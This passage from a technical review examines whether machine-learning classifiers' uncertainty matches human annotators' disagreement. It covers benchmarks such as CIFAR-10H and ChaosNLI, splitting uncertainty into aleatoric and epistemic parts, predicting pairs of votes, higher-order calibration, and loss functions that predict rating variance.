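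The results on CIFAR-N are harder to explain. Having few votes per image would lower the correlation, but something else is probably responsible for a value this low, perhaps how the votes were collected or matched to the images. ImageNet-16H has about as few votes per image and reaches 0.35. Sampling noise alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.22 to 0.005 only if the human entropies had a reliability of about 0.0005, meaning that they contained almost no information.

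In Mendes and colleagues' table, the correlations also vary with the difficulty of the images, although the paper reports no clear pattern. On images that people classified correctly and the model got wrong, the correlations were close to zero for every method, at most 0.05 on CIFAR-10H and 0.10 on ImageNet-16H. Dropout's correlations on the two datasets were 0.21 and 0.22 when people and the model were both right, and 0.24 and 0.29 when people were wrong. The model's uncertainty on images that only it gets wrong therefore seems to have little to do with human disagreement, though human entropy may also vary less within that group, which would lower the correlation.

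A larger comparison also found little difference between methods. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested 18 methods on ImageNet using the same ResNet-50 architecture. Nearly all of them, including an ordinary network, produced uncertainty scores that had a rank correlation with annotator entropy between 0.37 and 0.46. The exception was a method designed to detect unfamiliar images, whose scores were unrelated to human disagreement.

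Mucsányi and colleagues point out that ties in the human entropies keep the best possible correlation below 1. They don't know how far below, but the gap could be large on a dataset of mostly clear images. If 80% of the images had unanimous labels, for example, the limit would be √(1 − 0.8³) = 0.70, and a score of 0.46 would be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

The same study also tested whether methods could separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. One popular formula treats the average entropy of several predictions as aleatoric and the disagreement among those predictions as epistemic. On ImageNet, the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods to which the formula applied. An estimate labeled "aleatoric" therefore may not measure human disagreement separately from the model's ignorance.

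### Sentiment, emotion and hate speech

People disagree more about text, but the correlations are no higher. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) trained three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) on majority labels. They used GoEmotions reduced to nine categories (an average of 2.8 annotators per item), film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (5.6), and posts from the social network Gab labeled as hateful or not (3.1).

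They compared ordinary training with dropout, ensembles of five models, and label smoothing. As a reference, they trained models on the annotators' vote shares. The table gives averages over the three language models. Correlation is measured between model entropy and human entropy. Distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions and the human vote shares, so lower is better.

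| Method | Emotion: correlation | Emotion: distance | Reviews: correlation | Reviews: distance | Hate speech: correlation | Hate speech: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.084 | 0.342 | 0.081 | 0.150 | 0.036 | 0.208 |
| Ensemble | 0.218 | 0.285 | 0.212 | 0.115 | 0.073 | 0.165 |
| Dropout | 0.216 | 0.294 | 0.167 | 0.125 | 0.084 | 0.176 |
| Label smoothing | 0.155 | 0.340 | 0.135 | 0.084 | 0.046 | 0.132 |
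| Vote shares | 0.375 | 0.382 | 0.290 | 0.070 | 0.375 | 0.104 |

With so few votes per item, even a perfect model would have a correlation well below 1. But the models trained on vote shares were tested against the same noisy votes and reached 0.29 to 0.38, so noise can't explain all of the shortfall. For emotion and reviews, the ensemble's correlation was more than half that of the models trained on vote shares. For hate speech, no method trained on majority labels reached a quarter of theirs.

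Label smoothing brought the models closer to the vote shares than ensembles did for reviews and hate speech, but it was worse at showing which items people disputed. This fits with how label smoothing adds the same amount of doubt to every training item, whether people disagreed or not.

Alies and colleagues then tested whether the methods could flag disputed items. On film reviews, 42.8% of the items counted as disputed, so a program that never flagged anything would be wrong 42.8% of the time. The ensemble was wrong on 39.8%, dropout on 42.8% and label smoothing on 45.7%. With BERT, only 18 reviews were among the 100 most uncertain under all three methods. A correlation of about 0.2 is clearly above chance but of little use for choosing individual items to send for review.

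The models' mistakes resembled human disagreement more closely than their entropies did. In GoEmotions, BERT and the other models often mistook approval for neutral or annoyance for disapproval, and annotators often gave both labels in these pairs to the same comment. The paper says that half of the ten most common mistakes match the ten most common combinations of human labels, but its lists show nine matches. The models apparently learned which emotions are easy to confuse, but not which comments people confuse them on.

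### Confidence in the majority label

The strongest correlations on subjective text are based on a different definition of confidence. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on three collections of toxic or offensive posts, with only one label per post, so the training data didn't show where annotators disagreed. For each post, they correlated the model's confidence with agreement, the share of annotators who had chosen the majority label. The correlations were 0.44, 0.37 and 0.45, so confidence tended to be lower on posts where annotators disagreed more.

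Anand and colleagues used the probability that the model gave to the recorded label, averaged over five passes through the training data. This average falls whenever the model favors a different label, even if the model is certain of its answer.

For example, suppose a yes/no classifier always gives its own answer a probability of 0.95. Its answer matches the recorded label on 95% of the posts where annotators were unanimous, but on only 60% of the posts where they split three to two. The average probability it gives the recorded label is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905 on the unanimous posts and 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59 on the split ones. Confidence in Anand and colleagues' sense therefore falls sharply with disagreement, even though the classifier's predictions have the same entropy on every post.

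In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared both kinds of measure on ChaosNLI. They used 24 small versions of BERT and 25 classifiers built from larger language models, all trained on the single labels of SNLI or MNLI. The table gives rank correlations with human entropy. The last column uses one minus the probability of the recorded label, averaged over training, so this measure rises as Anand and colleagues' confidence falls.

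| Items and models | Model entropy | One minus probability of the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, small | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| SNLI, larger | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| MNLI, small | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| MNLI, larger | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Measures that use the recorded label predict disagreement better partly because models make more mistakes where people disagree. When an SNLI item that most of the small models got wrong is paired with one that most got right, the first has more human dissent 72% of the time. On MNLI, the figure is 58%. But these measures can't predict disagreement on a new item, because its majority label isn't known yet. Only the entropy column shows how well a model's own uncertainty would predict disagreement in practice.

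### Different results on the same sentences

Results on ChaosNLI vary widely. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) also trained on its majority labels, but got an entropy correlation of only 0.130, compared with Kohli's 0.487. They trained a small network on the output of a fixed general-purpose language model. The small network predicted the majority label on 52% of test items, compared with 77% for Kohli's network.

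Low accuracy may explain much of this gap, because a model that often misclassifies the sentences has many reasons to be uncertain that people don't share. Mickus and colleagues say that better-trained models might have matched people more closely. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Singh and Pakrashi's CIFAR-10H models were right far more often than their FER+ models, yet had lower correlations.

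The choice of test items also matters. Singh and colleagues tested a small network trained on majority labels on 1,103 CIFAR-10H images, selected to cover the range of human entropy more evenly, and found a correlation of 0.35. This isn't directly comparable with results on all 10,000 images, because removing most of the clear photographs changes how much human entropy varies across the test set. Another small network trained on majority labels reached 0.33 on judgments of politeness.

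### How single labels can reveal disagreement

Even when every training item has just one label, similar items often have different labels. If a network can't tell a group of similar items apart, its best prediction for each is the mix of labels in the group. In *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2024) describe softmax probabilities as an approximation of the true distribution of labels for an input, with an error that depends on the amount of training data and the model's design.

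A classifier's predictions can be less certain where people disagree even if it was trained on majority labels, because most of those labels come from only a few votes. Suppose that, for each picture in a group, 60% of people would say it shows a cat. If one person labels each picture, about 60% of the labels will be "cat". With a majority vote of three people, the share is about 65%, with five it is 68%, and with 51 it is about 93%. Small panels therefore leave some of the disagreement in the training labels. A model trained on these labels can be less certain about such pictures, though it will understate how much people disagree. Larger panels make majority labels more reliable but hide more of the disagreement.

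Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, has a similar effect. A network can give a label a probability of 1 only if that label's score is infinitely higher than the others. Penalizing large weights and stopping training early keep the gaps between scores small, which leaves some probability on the other labels. The gaps tend to be smallest for items with features of two categories.

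Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by w × x, where x measures how catlike the picture is and w is a learned weight. With w = 1, a clear cat at x = 3 gets a probability of 0.95 and a doubtful one at x = 1 gets 0.73. If longer training raises w to 10, both get more than 0.999. The clear cat still ranks higher, but the predictions now show almost no uncertainty about either picture.

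Real networks can also memorize the labels of individual items, and then their uncertainty no longer even ranks items by how much people disagree. Singh and colleagues found that models trained on majority labels began to overfit earlier than models trained on vote shares. Memorization may partly explain the very low correlations that Alies and colleagues got from ordinary training, since they made 14 passes through fairly small datasets. If so, averaging several models would help by lowering confidence on items where their memorized answers differ.

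Ordinary classifiers often give the probability left over from their first choice to similar categories, but not necessarily in proportion to how many people would choose each one. Peterson and colleagues show photographs for which their best conventionally trained network and the annotators had the same first choice but differed systematically on the other labels.

Training a network to model images as well as their labels can also bring its predictions closer to people's judgments. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network on CIFAR-10's ordinary labels, without human votes. The versions ranged from one trained only to classify images to one trained only to learn which images are probable. A version that mixed the two goals matched the CIFAR-10H votes best. But they measured the match by cross-entropy, which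 also improves when an overconfident model becomes less certain about every image.

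## Is the match real, or only general confidence?

Ordinary classifiers tend to be less certain about items that divide people, but this can happen even if their uncertainty isn't an estimate of how people would vote. Suppose readers split over long, sarcastic comments, and a classifier often mislabels these comments and has low confidence in its answers. Its uncertainty will correlate with human disagreement, but it may be just as uncertain about a comment in unfamiliar slang that people would all label the same way. If confidence falls on every kind of difficult item, it will partly match human disagreement, because disagreement is one kind of difficulty.

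### Difficulty as a common cause

Language models misclassify contested sentence pairs more often than clear ones, as Mickus and colleagues found, so difficulty could produce both the human disagreement and the models' uncertainty. Researchers can check this with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities correlate after removing what a third predicts about each. For model uncertainty u, human spread h and difficulty d, it is

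r(u,h | d) = [r(u,h) − r(u,d) · r(h,d)] / √[(1 − r(u,d)²)(1 − r(h,d)²)].

On SNLI, the small models' average entropy had a rank correlation of 0.39 with human entropy. The share of models that chose the wrong label, which can serve as a measure of difficulty, had a correlation of 0.40 with human entropy. How much of the match remains after controlling for difficulty depends on how strongly the models' entropy correlates with that share. If that correlation is 0.5, the partial correlation between model and human entropy is 0.24, more than half the original value. If it is 0.9, the partial correlation is only 0.08. Mickus and colleagues compare their measures two at a time, which leaves both possibilities open.

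Their results do show that a model's uncertainty does not simply rise with difficulty. In one plot, uncertainty was low on the easiest items, higher on items of medium difficulty, and low again on the items the models most consistently got wrong, where they were often confident in the same wrong answer.

Controlling for mistakes is also an imperfect test. When people split 51 to 49, the majority label is close to a coin toss, so a model that predicts the votes almost perfectly can still get the "wrong" answer. Removing the effect of such mistakes removes some of the real match. Some of the effect of difficulty can also remain after the adjustment, because the share of models that fail is only a rough measure of difficulty.

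Mickus and colleagues also trained models on DynaSent, a dataset in which five people judged the sentiment of each sentence. Replacing majority labels with vote shares raised the entropy correlation from 0.121 to 0.200 for the larger models, but only from 0.127 to 0.140 for the small ones. The votes therefore contained some information about disagreement that the larger models had not learned from majority labels.

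### The average predicts much of the spread

For yes/no labels, the mean is the share of people who say "yes", and the variance, p(1 − p), follows from it. A model that predicts the share correctly has therefore predicted the disagreement, and there is nothing further to learn. Ratings are different, because two comments can have the same average rating and very different spreads. Even so, the average limits the spread. Every rating y on a scale from a to b satisfies (y − a)(b − y) ≥ 0, and averaging this over all the raters gives

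variance ≤ (m − a)(b − m),

where m is the mean rating. On a scale from 0 to 4, a mean of 0.2 allows a variance of at most 0.76, while a mean of 2 allows anything from 0, if everyone chooses 2, to 4, if people split evenly between the two ends.

A program can therefore appear to predict disagreement when it predicts only the average. Suppose four comments have mean ratings of 0.2, 1, 2 and 2, and variances of 0.16, 0.8, 0.4 and 2.0. A program that has only the means, and predicts a variance of m(4 − m) for a comment with mean m, gets a variance correlation of 0.60. But it predicts the same variance for the third and fourth comments, although people disagree far more about the fourth.

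The remedy is to compare items with similar means, or to calculate a partial correlation that controls for the mean. Because the relationship between variance and mean is curved, the control for a scale from 0 to b should be m(b − m) or something similar, where m is the mean, rather than m itself. In a symmetric set of ratings, the variance can have no linear correlation with the mean and still depend heavily on it.

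*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* provides indirect evidence on this point. It introduces an "opposition index" for items on which raters take opposing sides, and finds that models often underestimate the index where it is high. A model that relied on the average rating would make this error, since it would treat a comment that everyone finds mildly offensive the same as one that half the raters find harmless and half find outrageous. But models also tend to underestimate any rare, extreme value, so the error doesn't prove that they rely on the average.

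*Emotion Ratings* (2021) asked annotators whether a text expressed an emotion, how intense the emotion was and how confident they were. Both intensity and confidence helped explain why annotators' yes/no decisions differed. The paper raises the possibility that classifiers trained to predict intensity might instead be predicting annotators' confidence, but doesn't test it. Conversely, a model that had learned only how strongly a text expresses an emotion could seem to predict disagreement about it.

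### A correlation that vanishes

Researchers can test whether predicted spread adds information beyond the model's confidence by grouping items with similar confidence and measuring the correlation between predicted spread and the spread of human ratings within each group. The table shows eight invented comments rated from 0 to 4.

| Comment | Confidence | Predicted variance | Human variance |
|---|---|---|---|
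| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| H | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Over all eight comments, the variance correlation is 0.79, but within each confidence group it is exactly 0, and so is the partial correlation with confidence held fixed. The predicted variance identifies the low-confidence comments, where people disagree more, but the confidence already does that.

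If we swap the human variances of B and C, and those of F and G, the correlation between predicted and human variance becomes 1 within each group, but the overall correlation rises only from 0.79 to 0.96. An overall correlation mostly reflects the difference between confident and unconfident predictions, so it can be high whether or not the predicted spread contains any further information.

This test is impossible for a single predictive distribution over two labels, because its confidence c fixes its variance at c(1 − c). With three labels, uncertainty can vary somewhat at the same confidence. At a confidence of 0.6, the entropy is 0.673 if one other label has all the remaining probability and 0.950 if the other two share it equally. Uncertainty can vary much more with ratings. If a model puts 0.6 on one end of a scale from 0 to 4 and 0.4 on another rating, the variance is 0.24 if the two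 ratings are adjacent and 3.84 if they are at opposite ends.

A correlation of zero within groups shows only that the predicted spread adds nothing to confidence. The model may still have learned from the votes that people disagree about some items, and become less confident about those items as a result. The correlation can also shrink because human spread varies less within a group than across the whole dataset, so noise from small numbers of votes has a larger effect. Researchers would need to estimate the highest achievable correlation separately for each group.

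### Unfamiliar items that people agree on

A second test distinguishes general confidence from a forecast of the votes. It compares unfamiliar items on which people agree with familiar items on which they don't. The first kind could be a clear photograph of a dog from an angle missing from the training data, and the second a blurry photograph that could show a cat or a dog, with many like it in the training data. Predicted spread should be low for the first photograph and high for the second if it is a forecast of the votes, but may be high for both if it is general uncertainty.

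An experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues comes close to this test. They mixed ImageNet photographs with digitally corrupted versions that lowered a network's accuracy by 27%, and checked how often a method assigned higher uncertainty to a corrupted image than to an uncorrupted one. The worst of the 18 methods did so in 67.5% of pairs. A standard network's uncertainty therefore rises on unfamiliar images as well as on uncorrupted images that divide annotators. But nobody collected votes on the corrupted images, and some corruptions may have made people less certain too.

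The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training data, detected corrupted images best, but it was also the method whose scores were unrelated to human disagreement. Those scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty, so the two could serve as separate signals. The method had an unfair advantage, though, because Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it, and none of the others, to detect corruptions of the same strength as those in the test. The advantage disappeared when they made the test corruptions one level stronger.

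### What moral judgments and model uncertainty have in common

In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) examined which features of a text are associated with human disagreement and which with model uncertainty. They used 35,000 tweets and 16,000 Reddit posts labelled for moral foundations, such as care and fairness, and 9,000 arguments labelled for 20 human values. Most texts had three to five annotators, who could each choose several labels. They measured disagreement as the entropy of each yes/no label, averaged over all labels.

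The table gives the rank correlation between human and model entropy for two versions of the language model RoBERTa. One is an ensemble of five copies trained on majority labels, and the other is a single copy trained on vote shares.

| Data | Majority labels | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Human values | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Moral foundations, Reddit | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Moral foundations, tweets | 0.51 | 0.54 |

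The correlation for tweets is among the highest for any model trained on majority labels, but the link between average and spread may account for some of it. If a tweet has no moral content, nearly everyone says "no" to every foundation and a good classifier gives each a probability near zero, so the entropy of people's answers and the entropy of the model's predictions are both low. A model could therefore get a high correlation by separating tweets that make a moral point from those that don't, without predicting which moral points people would dispute, but Falk and Lapesa don't test this possibility.

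They then used regression to see how much of the variation in entropy they could predict from a text's length, readability, emotional tone, named entities, irony and similar features. These features predicted 2.9% of the variation in human disagreement on the human values dataset, 9.7% on Reddit and 18.0% on tweets. The same features predicted more of the variation in model uncertainty on two of the three datasets, with 5% to 16% on human values and up to 18% on Reddit.

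These percentages limit how much of the correlation the features can explain. If the features predict a share R²ₕ of the variation in human entropy and R²ₘ of the variation in model entropy, they can contribute at most √(R²ₕ · R²ₘ) to the correlation between the two. This limit is about 0.07 for human values and 0.13 for Reddit, less than half of the correlation for either version of RoBERTa. It is approximate because the regressions use ordinary values and the correlations use ranks. The match therefore doesn't come mainly from long or emotional texts being harder for everyone, but it could come from other kinds of difficulty that the features don't measure.

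People disagreed more about longer texts. Models trained with information about individual votes were also more uncertain about these texts, but models trained on majority labels were less uncertain about them.

Training on vote shares also left the model too uncertain about Reddit posts that people agreed on. Its average entropy on these posts was 0.087 above the annotators', while the ensemble's was 0.109 below. A general loss of confidence explains some of the change, but it can't explain all of it, because lowering confidence equally on every post wouldn't have raised the rank correlation from 0.29 to 0.41.

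Neither Falk and Lapesa nor Mickus and colleagues compare human and model entropy with confidence held fixed. The evidence is therefore indirect both for and against the view that the match reflects only general confidence.

### Splitting a model's uncertainty in two

Many researchers hope to separate human disagreement from a model's ignorance by using several predictions for each item, from an ensemble or from dropout. If f₁ to f_M are the M predicted distributions and f̄ is their average, the entropy of the average splits into

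H(f̄) = (1/M) Σⱼ H(fⱼ) + (1/M) Σⱼ KL(fⱼ‖f̄).

The first term on the right is the average entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement among the predictions, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two networks both give a comment a 0.5 probability of being toxic. The total entropy is 0.693, all of it average entropy. If one network instead gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average prediction and total entropy are unchanged, but the average entropy is only 0.056, and the remaining 0.637 comes from disagreement between the networks. The first result suggests that people are divided over the comment, and the second that the networks haven't learned the answer.

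The formula is an identity, so it holds even when the predictions are wrong. Its two parts describe only the networks, not people. If both networks lack the same information, both may give 0.5 to a comment that every reader would call toxic, and the formula will wrongly count all the uncertainty as human disagreement. The two parts also can't add up to more than the maximum entropy, so when the average entropy is at its maximum, the disagreement between the networks must be zero.

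*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) reported early evidence that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty affect each other. Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.78 or more between the two estimates on ImageNet. The correlations were mostly higher on CIFAR-10, at 0.93 or more for 11 of the 12 methods.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs, and models learn less about kinds of image they rarely see. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues correlated the annotators' entropy with another measure of epistemic uncertainty and got at most 0.45. They conclude that correlations above 0.78 are a failure of the formulas. But 0.45 is probably too low, because ties and sampling noise in the annotators' entropy weaken any correlation with it. The gap between 0.45 and 0.78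 therefore overstates the failure by an unknown amount.

### A reply: change one source at a time

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, argue that a correlation between the two estimates doesn't show that either is wrong. If ambiguous images are also the ones that a model has learned least about, two accurate estimates should correlate. They go further and call the correlation a necessary consequence of valid estimates, which is true only if the estimates are accurate enough. Two estimates that each correlate weakly with the truth can be unrelated to one another.

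They also warn against testing each estimate only against its own source. Total uncertainty rises with both ambiguity and ignorance, so it would pass both tests without separating the two. A good estimate must respond to its own source and stay unchanged when only the other source changes.

De Jong and colleagues tested this with two experiments. In the first, they trained networks on 1% to 100% of the data, which changes how much a network learns but not how ambiguous the images are. In the second, they randomly changed the labels of 0% to 100% of the training images, which makes the labels less predictable without removing any images. In both, they measured how closely each uncertainty estimate followed the network's error rate.

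The table gives the results for two ensembles on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The ideal value is 1 in the first two rows and 0 in the last two. The ImageNet values in the last two rows give the size of the correlation but not its direction.

| Correlation with the error rate | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, as label noise changes | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
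| Disagreement, as data size changes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Disagreement, as label noise changes | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Average entropy, as data size changes | −0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

On ImageNet, disagreement among the networks behaved almost perfectly, changing with the amount of training data but not with label noise. Average entropy changed with label noise but also with the amount of data, even though the images were equally ambiguous throughout. This is the more serious failure here, because average entropy is the part that researchers compare with human votes.

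Pretraining made the separation worse. In the pretrained ensemble, both parts rose and fell with the error rate regardless of what caused the errors, much as a single confidence signal would. De Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining may explain some of Mucsányi and colleagues' results, since their ImageNet networks were pretrained. Text classifiers are also usually pretrained, but these experiments didn't test any.

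The reply doesn't show that average entropy measures human disagreement, and it doesn't test this directly. Random label changes affect all images equally, while people disagree mainly about particular ones. De Jong and colleagues also compare averages over whole datasets and acknowledge that good results at that level don't guarantee good results for individual items.

### Why two votes reveal what one cannot

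Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, show that the difficulty lies partly in the data. In their example, a model can't tell a large group of X-rays apart and gives each one a 50% probability that the patient needs a cast. Doctors might be split on every X-ray, or half the X-rays might clearly require a cast and half clearly not. With one doctor's label per X-ray, both cases produce equal numbers of "yes" and "no".

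The law of total variance makes this exact. Let p be the share of people who would say "yes" to an item, which can differ from item to item within the group, and let p̄ be its average. If Y is one person's vote on a randomly chosen item, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p) = p̄(1 − p̄).

E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of human votes on an item. Var(p) is the variation between items that the model treats as identical, so it measures what the model has failed to learn. With one vote per item, we can estimate only p̄, which gives the sum of the two terms, and any division of that sum fits the data equally well.

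A second, independent vote on each item separates them. The chance that both people say "yes" to a given item is p², so over the whole group it is E[p²]. Subtracting p̄² gives the covariance of the two votes:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[p²] − p̄² = Var(p).

The two people differ with probability 2E[p(1 − p)], so the average human variance is half the rate of differing pairs. A single vote per item gives the same result in the three groups below.

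| Items in the group | "Yes" with one vote | Pairs that differ | Average human variance | Variance between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All split 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half split 80/20, half 20/80 | 50% | 32% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Half unanimous "yes", half unanimous "no" | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |

The two votes must come from people who answer independently. If the second doctor sees the first doctor's answer, the pairs will agree too often and human disagreement will seem smaller than it is. Careless answers make it seem larger, because a slip and a difference of opinion look the same in a pair of votes.

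### Training a model to predict pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict two people's labels for the same item, then test whether seeing the first label changes its prediction of the second. They call such a change "cheating", by analogy with a student who benefits from seeing a neighbour's answer only if the student doesn't already know it.

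Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. If people are evenly split on every item of this kind, one person's "yes" reveals nothing about the next person's answer, and the second prediction should stay at 0.5. If the items are all clear but the model can't tell which are which, one "yes" settles the matter, and the prediction should rise to 1. The estimated variance of the true share around the model's prediction is

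V = f(yes) × [f(yes | first person said yes) − f(yes)].

This is 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. For the mixed group in the table above, the second prediction should be 0.68, so V = 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. Subtracting that from the total of 0.25 leaves an estimated human variance of 0.16, which is correct. Johnson and colleagues prove that the estimates of V are right on average if the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated.

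They tested the method on CIFAR-10H. They first trained networks on a separate set of CIFAR-10 images with three labels each, then on half of the CIFAR-10H images, and evaluated them on the other 5,000. A harder version added classes, which made the labels more random, and scrambled the middle of each image. The table compares each method's estimated and actual squared error, measured against the human vote shares and summed over the classes.

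| Method | Standard: estimated | Standard: actual | Harder: estimated | Harder: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1 − f), treating all uncertainty as error | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware network (SNGP) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

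The ensemble's error nearly tripled on the harder version, but disagreement among its networks didn't change. All eight networks had the same trouble with the scrambled images, so comparing them couldn't reveal it. Pair prediction tracked the increase closely.

The first row also gives a rough estimate of how much of a network's uncertainty is human disagreement. If the network is calibrated against individual votes, its total variance of 0.142 is the sum of the human variance and its squared error. Subtracting the squared error of 0.065 leaves 0.077, so human disagreement made up a little over half of the total. This network learned from individual annotators' labels, and that share would probably be lower for one trained on majority labels. The share is also an average, so it doesn't show how well the network identified the photographs that people dispute.

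Two votes per item can also test a model that wasn't trained on pairs. Johnson and colleagues multiply the two prediction errors, (y₁ − f)(y₂ − f). For each item, the expected product is (p − f)², the squared distance between the true share of people who would say "yes", p, and the model's prediction, f. If the true share is 70% and the model predicts 0.9, the product averages 0.04. The squared error against a single vote averages 0.25 because it also includes the human variance of 0.21.

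### Higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to more than two votes. Their models output a mixture of distributions, such as "half of these items split 80/20 and half split 20/80". A model is higher-order calibrated if, among the items that receive the same mixture, the real vote distributions occur in the proportions the mixture gives. They prove that the average entropy of the distributions in the mixture then equals the average entropy of the human votes on those items. The rest of the model's uncertainty is the average KL divergence between the items' vote distributions and their overall mean.

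This connects the entropy split to people, which the split doesn't do by itself, and researchers can check it with a fixed number of votes per item. Two votes are enough if they measure spread as 4p(1 − p), which is twice the rate at which two votes on the same item differ. They need more votes for ordinary entropy, because no finite number determines its average exactly.

Their simplest method groups items by an ordinary classifier's predictions. It then collects several votes on each item in a calibration set and uses each group's vote shares as the predicted mixture for every new item in that group. On CIFAR-10H they used 100 groups, one for each combination of top label and confidence range, with ten ranges. The estimates of average human entropy became more accurate with more votes per calibration image, and improved significantly with more than two.

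Ahdritz and colleagues also looked at the images for which a well-calibrated model's uncertainty was most heavily epistemic or most heavily aleatoric. The epistemic images tended to show objects from odd angles or in tight close-up, and people found them easy to identify. The aleatoric images were usually poor or ambiguous and had divided the annotators. One of them, a picture of a cat in someone's arms, doesn't look ambiguous but had split the vote.

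The guarantee applies only to each group's average. With the simple method, every photograph that the classifier labels "cat" with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 gets the same estimate of human entropy. That estimate can be right on average without showing which of those photographs people disagree about. To test whether a model can identify them, researchers would have to take items with the same top label and similar confidence, split them by high and low predicted spread, and check whether two people disagree more often on the items with high predicted spread. Two votes per item are enough for this test if each group has enough items.

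## Can a model be trained to predict the spread itself?

Most of the models described so far learned to predict labels, and researchers then calculated a spread from their probabilities. A model can instead learn to predict disagreement, by outputting a mean and a variance, a variance alone, a share for every label, or a separate prediction for each annotator. These designs can produce different estimates from the same data because only some of them separate human disagreement from the model's own uncertainty.

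### A mean and a variance

For ratings, a network can have two outputs, a predicted mean μ and a predicted variance σ². Training treats each rating y as a draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and variance. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the rating's probability density, which, apart from a constant, is

L = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

With a larger σ², a wrong mean adds less to the penalty, but the first term grows. If the average squared distance of the ratings from μ is D, the penalty is lowest at σ² = D. As in variance calibration, D is v + (m − μ)² for an item whose ratings have mean m and variance v, so the predicted variance includes the model's squared error in the mean.

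Suppose a film's ratings average 3 with a variance of 0.5, and the network predicts a mean of 2. The best variance for it to predict is 0.5 plus the squared error in the mean, which is 1. The total, 1.5, is three times the human variance. With only one rating per film, you can't tell how much of the 1.5 is disagreement. The predicted mean has to be right for each film, not just on average. If the network can't distinguish films that average 2 from films that average 4, it predicts 3 for all of them and overstates each film's variance by 1.

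Overfitting has the opposite effect, because a large network can memorize each training item's single rating, set μ equal to it, and lower the penalty without limit by shrinking σ² towards zero.

Collecting more ratings doesn't fix the formula. Raj Prabhu, Lehmann-Willenbrock and Gerkmann (2022), in *End-to-End Label Uncertainty Modeling in Speech Emotion Recognition using Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks on recordings that about six people had rated continuously for emotion. Their penalty compares a Gaussian with the annotators' mean m and standard deviation s to one with the network's predictions m̂ and ŝ:

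KL = ln(ŝ/s) + [s² + (m − m̂)²] / (2ŝ²) − ½.

For any given m̂, this is lowest when ŝ² = s² + (m − m̂)². The network's predicted spread therefore still includes its error in the mean, even though the training data contain the human spread.

### Regression on the observed variance

Half the squared difference between two people's ratings, ½(y₁ − y₂)², averages v whatever mean the network predicts. With more than two ratings, the sample variance s² (dividing by n − 1) has the same property. Direct regression gives the network one output, v̂, and minimizes

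L = (v̂ − s²)².

If the network can't distinguish between the items in a group, its best output is their average human variance, which doesn't include any error in the mean. The method needs at least two ratings per item, and each target is very noisy when there are only a few. Johnson and colleagues' pair prediction uses the same information, but it also predicts the labels.

Raj Prabhu and colleagues compared their Gaussian penalty with direct regression on the standard deviation. They used AVEC'16, which has about two hours of conversations between pairs of people, and MSP-Conversation, which has about 15 hours of podcasts. Annotators rated arousal (how activated a speaker sounded) and valence (how pleasant the emotion was). The table gives the concordance correlation between predicted and human standard deviations. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when predictions are too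 large or too small.

| Training | AVEC'16, arousal | AVEC'16, valence | MSP, arousal | MSP, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spread in the penalty | 0.077 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.022 |
| Direct regression | 0.310 | 0.032 | 0.107 | 0.030 |
| Gaussian | 0.361 | 0.048 | 0.111 | 0.029 |
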